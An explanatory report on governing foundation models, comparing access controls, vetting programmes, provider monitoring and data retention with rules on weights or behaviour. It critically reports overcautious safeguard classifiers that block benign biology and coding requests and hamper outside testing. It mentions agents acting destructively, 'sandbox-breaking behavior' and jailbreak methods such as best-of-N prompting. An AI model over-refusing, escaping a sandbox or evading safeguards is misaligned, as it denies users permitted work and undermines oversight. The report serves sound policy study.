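# Controlling access to foundation models: does it work better than rules on their weights or behaviour?

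## What is the difference between controlling access to a model and regulating its weights or behaviour?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can put to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. Some of those uses are harmful. For example, a model that can help a company find flaws in its software can also help an intruder find them. Developers and governments can respond by controlling who may use the model, receive a copy of it, or have the computing power to run it. Or they can leave access open and make rules about the trained model itself, what it does, or what people do with it.

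Regulating AI models is roughly comparable to regulating cars. States license drivers, set standards for brakes and fine people for speeding, and few people think any one of these makes the others pointless. An important difference is that a model, unlike a car, can be copied for free and posted on the internet.

### A file or a service

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who has the weights can copy, run and modify the model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The file is large but portable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard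 drive.

A developer can publish the file containing a model's weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep the file on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which makes the model hosted. Other software reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests and getting answers.

A developer keeps control of a model after launch only by hosting it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and retire the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers,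 but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A host can also fix a fault for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

### Following one request

An access control is a rule or technical barrier that limits who may use a model, and for what. For example, a programmer might paste some code into an application and ask the model behind it to find the security flaw. The application sends the request to the provider through the API, under a customer's account. The provider can refuse the request because of who is asking, for instance if it has banned the customer or has not approved them for security work.

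If the account is in order, the request goes through a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Users can sometimes get past such safeguards with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak.

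The request then runs on chips in a data centre, which may belong to a cloud company rather than the model's developer. A compute restriction limits who may obtain or rent such computing power. Cloud companies could check customers' identities at this point, as some scholars want them to do for customers who train models, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the task is different. Training customers tend to be large and easy to identify, and they commit to long jobs, whereas requests to finished models arrive in great numbers and many are generated by other programs.

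A model's weights, running on chips, turn a request into an answer. Rules on weights can require tests of the trained model before anyone uses it, or safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Some laws impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model, called a training-compute threshold.

A programmer who asks a model about a flaw in some code can use the answer to fix the code or to break into someone's server. A law against break-ins is a rule on behaviour, and it applies however the intruder learned of the flaw. A requirement that a model never write working attack code, whoever asks, is also a rule on behaviour.

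In the example so far, the weights have stayed on the provider's machines. A distribution restriction governs who may receive, publish or pass on a copy of them. If the programmer downloads the model instead, the request goes to a machine that the programmer owns or rents. The provider can't stop the programmer by closing an account, and a classifier screens requests only if the programmer chooses to run one. Ansari distinguishes between the developer, the deployer who serves the model, the person who fine-tunes it and the user. Someone with a downloaded copy can be the deployer, fine-tuner and user at once.

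| Where the rule applies | Kind of control | What happens to it once people hold copies |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Access control | The developer can no longer enforce it on those copies |
| The copy | Distribution restriction | It can slow further spread but cannot recall the file |
| The hardware | Compute restriction | It still works where the model needs more computing power than the user has |
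| The weights | Rule on weights | Only what survives modification still protects anyone |
| The output | Rule on behaviour | Laws on people still apply; the provider's own filters do not |

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts developers' options for releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels.

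In the most closed arrangement, only the developer's staff use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Hosted access may be limited to a website or an app. An API also lets customers build products on the model, and some providers let them fine-tune it without handing over the weights. A gated download is more open, because the developer sends the weights to approved applicants. Anyone may download open weights, such as those of DeepSeek's R1, though some licences forbid certain uses. A fully open release also includes the training data and the code.

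According to Solaiman, each step toward openness makes outside audit and research easier and control harder. Up to and including the API, the developer can still cut off access. It loses that ability with a gated download, which gives approved users the weights themselves. Solaiman thought the gate had some value as a barrier but considered it unreliable, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see whether an approved user has passed on the file. Plans to open up slowly can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, meaning to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use Meta's licence prohibited.

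A developer can offer the same model at several levels of access at once. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls the whole set of arrangements an "access regime". In its example, a company shares weights with a government safety institute, offers fine-tuning to trusted researchers and gives the public a chat window. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5, offering the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

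### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) made the fullest early argument for controlling access in *Structured Access*. Structured access means controlling how a user interacts with an AI system. It aims to prevent the user from causing harm with the system, intentionally or not, and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The first aim depends heavily on the second, since a user who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards.

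Shevlane observes that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing it shares the information. A developer can instead let people use the tool without publishing it, and can allow some uses while blocking others. Withholding part of the information does not work nearly as well. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published it without the final code it needed to produce text. Users either could not use the model at all or found substitute code online and could use it without limits. Publishing more or less of the model could not have restricted them to harmless uses.

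Controls on use can be part of the software or the procedure around it. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or could refuse customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on reproduction include securing the weights and capping the number of queries, because a user with enough answers can train a new model on them (distillation). Shevlane thought some of these controls could work on a user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights, but called that "an uphill struggle".

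An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI (2020) offered through an API to approved customers. Anyone who wanted to launch an application had to pass a review of how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. OpenAI allowed some uses as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It said it did not publish the model because sales would pay for its research, the models were too big for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse, since access to a published model "cannot be adjusted" afterwards. Safety was therefore one motive among several, and we cannot tell from this case whether a company would keep such controls if they lost it customers.

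It also shows that OpenAI held the power, since it wrote the rules for GPT-3 and could rewrite them. Shevlane answered the objection that structured access centralises power in developers by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. He added that giving everyone a copy of a model leaves each person free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. That seems right, but it depends on institutions that GPT-3's customers did not have. Toh and Jain go further and want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide which models belong in which tier of access.

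In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues argue that debate has focused too much on release, meaning whether a developer makes a model available, and too little on whether people can use it. They divide access into resourcing (the hardware and money), technical usability (the skill and the interfaces) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, in the user's language). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has open weights, but running it locally takes at least eight specialised chips, which they price at about $200,000, excluding servers, whereas a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat interface can be accessible to far more people, including malicious ones with few technical skills.

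This affects control as well as fairness, because if a downloaded model is too big for its user's own machines, someone else has to host it and can refuse. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made a related point about legal takedown requests, saying that large or heavily used models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centres.

### Where the line falls

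A ban on publishing weights counts here as a distribution restriction because it limits who may have the weights without changing the model. "Rule on weights" covers only requirements on the trained model itself.

Other authors draw this distinction differently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats limits on open-weight models as restrictions on access, and Kembery and Reed count downloadable weights as one "access style" among others. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* groups bans on wide distribution, export controls and licensing requirements under the heading of restricting the availability of weights. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma replace the single scale from closed to open with a matrix in which data, weights, code and documentation can each be more or less open.

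If "access control" includes every limit on who gets anything, it covers most of the field, and there is little point in asking whether it works better than the alternatives. The narrower terms make the comparison more useful, but some measures still fit more than one category. A law that allows publication only after a model passes certain tests is a rule on weights, enforced by restricting distribution. A safeguard classifier on a hosted model is an access control because it limits what users may do, but it may also be how the provider complies with a rule on behaviour.

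### Five tests of practical oversight

Five questions cover most of what determines whether a control is practical, and they are connected. For instance, a provider can be selective only about what it can see, but watching every request reduces users' privacy.

- Visibility: can the overseer see who does what? By running GPT-3 through an API, as OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* recounts, the company learned that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.
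- Selectivity: can the overseer stop harm without stopping ordinary use? A classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.
- Reversibility: can the overseer undo a decision that turns out badly? Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, notes that a technology's effects often become clear only when they are already irreversible, and that a host who discovers serious harm can still withdraw the model or narrow its scope.
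- Coverage: what share of capable models does the control reach? Identity checks at every company that hosts models would miss a person who runs DeepSeek's R1 at home.
- Cost, including legitimacy: what do people lose in money, privacy and useful work, and do they accept the overseer's right to decide? Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from the models and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

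## What can a provider see and stop when a model runs only on its servers?

The provider of a hosted model could in principle monitor every request and answer. How much it sees in practice depends on what it stores, for how long, and who may read the records.

### From sign-up to ban

Oversight starts when a customer opens an account, because the provider ties each later request to that account and can trace a suspicious conversation back to the customer. An account usually falls well short of proving who the customer is. Ansari describes the large providers' practice as authenticated account identity rather than a full know-your-customer check. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

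For each request, the provider counts the tokens (word fragments) going in and out, including those the model generates while reasoning before it answers. It also records which region handled the request and limits how much each account can send. Providers built most of this for billing and managing capacity, but the same records can show when an account suddenly starts behaving oddly.

Next, safeguard classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers can also cut off an answer partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 takes over blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity, and the newer Opus 5 takes over those about biology and some kinds of AI development.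 No model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. For some categories, Anthropic charges for a request even if the classifier stops it before the model has written a word, which makes it expensive to probe the classifiers with thousands of variations.

The provider then stores the exchange, and other software searches the stored traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. The attack is obvious when the variations are viewed together, though any one of them might look like a clumsy question.

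If the software flags an account, a person may review it, and the provider can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. The provider can also use what it learned to retrain the classifier. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready before the end of the month.

### Which of these steps exist today

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers twenty mechanisms for governing a model while it is in use. Ansari rates each one against the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis at one or more of these companies.

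| Step | In commercial use | Only proposed or partly built |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Account identity, access limits for each deployment | |
| Request | Token counts, rate limits, records of region | Sorting requests by which parts of the model they activate (two to three years away) |
| Answer | Output filters, limits on what agents may do, visible reasoning | Proof that a given model produced a given answer (two to ten years away, depending on the method) |
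| Log and analysis | Request tracing, signed records of an agent's actions | Energy use per request (speculative) |
| Ban | Suspending or revoking a running deployment | |

Providers already have the tools to watch and stop their customers. Three of the five missing mechanisms would let an outsider verify what the provider is doing, for instance by having the provider run the model inside sealed hardware that certifies which model it ran. A regulator today would mostly have to rely on what the provider tells it.

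A rating of "deployable" means only that some company sells the underlying technology. Ansari assesses separately whether a mechanism would hold up against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of skill with four roles, from developer to user. Ansari rates output filtering as adequate against two of them, partly effective against five and inadequate against five, and rates no mechanism as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These are one scholar's judgements, though a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

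### The safety margin

A classifier has to draw a line between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous requests. In cybersecurity, many requests fall in between, because a program's owner and an intruder might ask about its flaws in identical words.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), as well as ambiguous ones. They also block a further band of requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

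The margin means that a dangerous request can look somewhat safer than it is and still get blocked. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can do. Many jailbreaks unlock a single narrow behaviour, and one that gets a user slightly past the line only gets them into the margin, where the requests were probably harmless anyway. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be of this minor kind. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would get a user all the way past the margin.

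Anthropic can set such a wide margin because a block inconveniences the user relatively little. Its launch post for Fable 5 argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. Anthropic is betting that the weaker model can handle these requests because it has less knowledge that would be dangerous to reveal. There is some evidence that the handover has its own risks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the September version, Fable 5.1, points out that every successful break in the attack tests in Anthropic's own system card ran on the fallback model.

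### What false alarms cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate would have varied widely between users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have run into the fallback constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never have seen it.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, spelling out benign uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped clinicians and people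 asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for professional drug development.

The safeguards also affected programmers. Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, which had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

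*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several outside organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. These refusals and fallbacks hamper oversight as well as customers, because independent testing is one of the few checks on what a provider says about its model.

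False alarms have kept falling. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, roughly half of Fable 5.1's blocks added nothing to safety, which suggests that the early margin reflected crude classifiers more than dangerous requests.

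### Why a flag is not proof

False alarms matter more when the provider is deciding whether to ban someone. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. Its classifier flags 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

It will flag 99 of the 100 malicious accounts. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is therefore

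99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. A provider that banned every flagged account would throw out about a hundred innocent customers for each malicious one. The cause is the rarity of malicious accounts, so a somewhat better classifier would not help much. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Requiring a second signal helps more. Suppose the provider has other tests that are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently of it.

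| Signals that must agree | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The provider misses one or two of the malicious accounts at each step and clears nearly all the innocent ones. But real signals are rarely independent. A security researcher who sets off one cyber classifier will probably set off another, because both respond to the same text. A useful second signal comes from a different source, such as a stolen password or a link to other accounts sending variations of the same prompt.

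A person then has to review the remaining flags. At ten minutes each, the flags in the first row of the table would take a reviewer about 1,700 hours, and those in the second about 33. So software narrows down the cases and people make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves.

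A provider can block a request on weak evidence, because a user blocked by mistake gets a slightly worse answer. It should not ban an account on the same evidence, since a company could lose a tool its staff depend on.

### Two campaigns that OpenAI caught

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, described both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

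The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which appear to have attracted little attention.

In both cases OpenAI found the accounts and closed them, but too late to prevent the campaigns from having some effect. The articles were already in print and the officials had issued their denials. Much of each operation was also out of OpenAI's reach, since it could not close a research centre or stop the operators from looking for another model.

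Anthropic describes the misuse it has seen only in general terms. The attempts it reports from mid-2026 range from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving AI agents that acted destructively on their own. In some cases the attackers had stolen a business customer's login details. Vetting at sign-up can't catch this because the account belongs to a respectable company. The provider can detect the theft only from a change in how the account is used.

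Such reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but they don't show what share it catches. Providers can only report the cases they found, and they choose which of those to publish.

### What stays out of sight

Some customers have arranged for the provider not to keep their data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, under zero data retention the company does not store prompts or answers after it responds. It still runs classifiers on each request and keeps their results, and if they flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. But if a pattern is visible only across many requests that each look harmless, Anthropic keeps little that would reveal it. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to monitor abuse, and approved customers can have their content left out of the logs or turn retention off.

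For this reason, Anthropic stopped offering the exemption for its most capable models. From June 9, 2026, any organisation that wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. In September the company announced that it would replace this rule for business customers, and let eligible ones use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the replacement was ready. During that time, Anthropic lacked the data from those customers that it had said it needed to detect the most sophisticated attacks.

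When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Google keeps abuse-monitoring data for 90 days as standard, and for 60 days under a special tier that covers Claude Fable and Mythos. An attacker who spreads work across several of these services leaves a partial record with each, and nobody necessarily combines them.

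An attacker can hide a project by splitting it into requests that each have an innocent explanation, even within one service. Someone who wants to break into a company could ask one day how its login software works, another day for a program that tests passwords, and a week later for help tidying up server logs. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts in this way, which is its main argument for storing data. Storage has limited use, because an attacker can take longer than 30 days, or can put the incriminating questions to an open-weight model on their own computer and use the hosted model for the rest.

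Dangerous and legitimate work can also look alike in biology, and no amount of logging solves this. Researchers who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A malicious actor can describe dangerous work as ordinary research, and a provider that reads every word may still be unable to tell the difference.

Finally, the provider can see little of what happens to an answer after it leaves the server. It can tell that it supplied a working script, but not whether the customer ran it on their own machine or on someone else's. An AI agent, however, sends the results of each step back to the model so that the model can choose the next one, and the classifiers check those results too. A provider can therefore see much more of an attack that an agent carries out than of one in which a person copies code out of a chat window.

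### The privacy objection

Monitoring raises privacy concerns because people tell these models things they would not tell anyone else, and companies give them confidential documents. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see privileged or non-public material, and a provider that stores their prompts becomes another outsider holding it. Some of the organisations that tested Fable 5 withheld their own prompts for a similar reason.

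Anthropic first responded by promising not to train models on the retained data. It also said that its staff could not read conversations by default, and that only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones. Each time they did, the access would be recorded in a log they could not alter. After 30 days, the company would delete everything except flagged material and what the law required it to keep.

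Many regulated customers found this hard to accept. Anthropic's second reply, announced in September, was a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now store their prompts and responses themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI is testing, called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

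These changes do improve privacy, but they don't remove the surveillance. Software that looks for misuse in a conversation has to read the conversation, wherever the file is stored. The new arrangement changes who sees the results, which weakens oversight in one respect. It suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password, because the bank and Anthropic want the same thing. It would do much less to stop a customer that was itself misusing the model, since the flags would go to the people under suspicion. Anthropic presumably relies on its choice of eligible customers to avoid this.

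The episode also bears on whether a provider would keep a control that drove customers away, which the GPT-3 case left open. Anthropic kept the automated scanning but stopped insisting on holding the data about three months after the rule took effect, and less than a month after OpenAI advertised an alternative. The concession went to customers with the bargaining power to ask for it. Zero retention has never covered Anthropic's consumer plans, so a large bank can now keep its conversations on its own servers, but an individual subscriber cannot.

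## How are users vetted for the most capable models?

Safeguard classifiers mostly classify requests by their content, so they are as likely to block a professional testing a bank's defences with its permission as someone who wants to rob it. To help only the professional, a provider has to find out who is asking. In a trusted-access programme, the provider vets applicants and gives those it approves a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

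### One model under two names

Anthropic's pairing of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos is the clearest example. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026), the two are still one underlying model and cost the same. Anyone may use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program.

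The public loses access to a fairly narrow set of capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable has been free to look for flaws in software since September. It still hands over requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs for flaws, or do penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. Outside the restricted fields, Mythos and Fable perform almost identically. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks.

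Approval loosens only the safeguards for the applicant's own field, so a security team with Mythos still runs into the biology classifiers.

The cyber programme also covers Anthropic's cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, probably because a cheaper model can outperform a restricted one when its classifiers are off. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users a few weeks earlier, scored 61.7%. Anthropic now uses vetting more to decide who gets weaker safeguards than to decide who gets which model.

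### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the current three-tier scheme on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
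| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants need a paid account. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work and how they will use the model.

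Applicants for the Red Team tier must show a track record. A testing firm can show that it was recently credited with finding a publicly catalogued flaw, or that it holds an industry accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference, contract or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier.

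These checks show who someone is and whether they can do the job, but much less about what they intend, since a skilled criminal could hold the same certificates. An in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic relies on the team's word for this.

The same goes for most of the security rules. Organisations attest that they use multi-factor login and, in the higher tiers, that they run background checks and control which devices staff use. Anthropic can enforce a few rules itself. On its developer platform, the Defense tier currently accepts only API keys (passwords for software) that expire within seven days, and from December 15 it will not accept API keys at all. These rules make it harder to use a stolen login, a kind of misuse that vetting at sign-up cannot catch.

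According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, an organisation might be refused access if its main business is not defensive work or if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

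### After approval

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is a September email that one applicant posted online. The programme had a single tier at the time. Anthropic told the applicant that it would stop blocking basic penetration testing and similar work by default, but only for one numbered account. Any other account the applicant's team used needed its own application.

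No approved user in any tier may destroy data on a mass scale, launch denial-of-service attacks, extort anyone or interfere in an election.

Approval also covers only an organisation's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties. A firm needs separate permission to do security work for clients, who may receive a finished report but not prompt the model themselves. Without this rule, one vetted firm could resell access to any number of people Anthropic had never checked.

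In return for looser safeguards, members accept closer monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data by default, and its staff review automated flags. However, organisations that already have zero data retention for Fable or Mythos may keep it inside the programme until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores logs with the customer, is available. This means that Anthropic retains the least data on some of the users with the fewest safeguards.

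Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawal takes effect immediately because the model is hosted. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. The terms provide no appeal to anyone outside the company.

### What Project Glasswing's members found

The Specialized tier grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let organisations use Mythos to secure important software before attackers had anything similar. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the project began with about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* lists Apple and Microsoft among them.

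In June Anthropic offered 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that by August it was focusing on critical infrastructure operators that met strict security requirements. The October programme absorbed Glasswing and opened Mythos to far more applicants. On November 30, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

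Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher.

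This large count is good evidence that vetted users did the work they had applied to do. It is weaker evidence that anyone is safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The outside experts Todd consulted for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* said that fixing flaws was the real bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it launched a wider security effort, that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The count also doesn't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found with a public model or their existing tools.

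### OpenAI's schemes, and biology

OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it, then applying to Anthropic's programme, and finding the two similar. Both are open to individuals, unlike Glasswing, which admitted only organisations.

In biology, OpenAI deals with institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, part of OpenAI's most capable range for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission.

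The terms make the customer responsible for much of the oversight. OpenAI asks the customer to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against rogue insiders, and a named person who watches how staff use the programme. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and it generally has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

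This makes sense for biology, where dangerous and legitimate experiments can look alike in a log. A supervisor who knows what the laboratory is working on may notice something OpenAI would miss. But it works only if the institution is honest and its supervisors pay attention. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older, even narrower scheme, open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

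Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The first participants joined in September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply through a public form.

### Checks on everyone else

Most people who use a hosted model never apply to a programme like these. Model providers usually ask for identity documents only when something prompts them to, whereas banks must carry out know-your-customer checks before opening an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may see a request when trying to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. The user photographs an ID and may take a selfie. A company called Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

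Since July, some users whose accounts Anthropic flags as possibly fraudulent may be able to clear themselves by proving their identity, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. This is a sensible use of identity checks, because a document gives the reviewer evidence from outside the suspicious text. Users Anthropic has already banned can appeal through a form, though the company's own staff make the decision.

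Sign-up checks on ordinary accounts do fail, sometimes on a large scale. Anthropic says people who distil its models often use thousands of fake accounts. A photo ID check would make each fake account more expensive, but it would require millions of ordinary customers to hand over their documents.

Providers also exclude whole groups of customers. Anthropic may ban accounts created in countries it does not serve. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Without the ownership rule, a firm in one of these regions could sign up through a foreign subsidiary. Enforcing the rule means tracing shareholders through several countries, and some registries do not show who ultimately owns a company.

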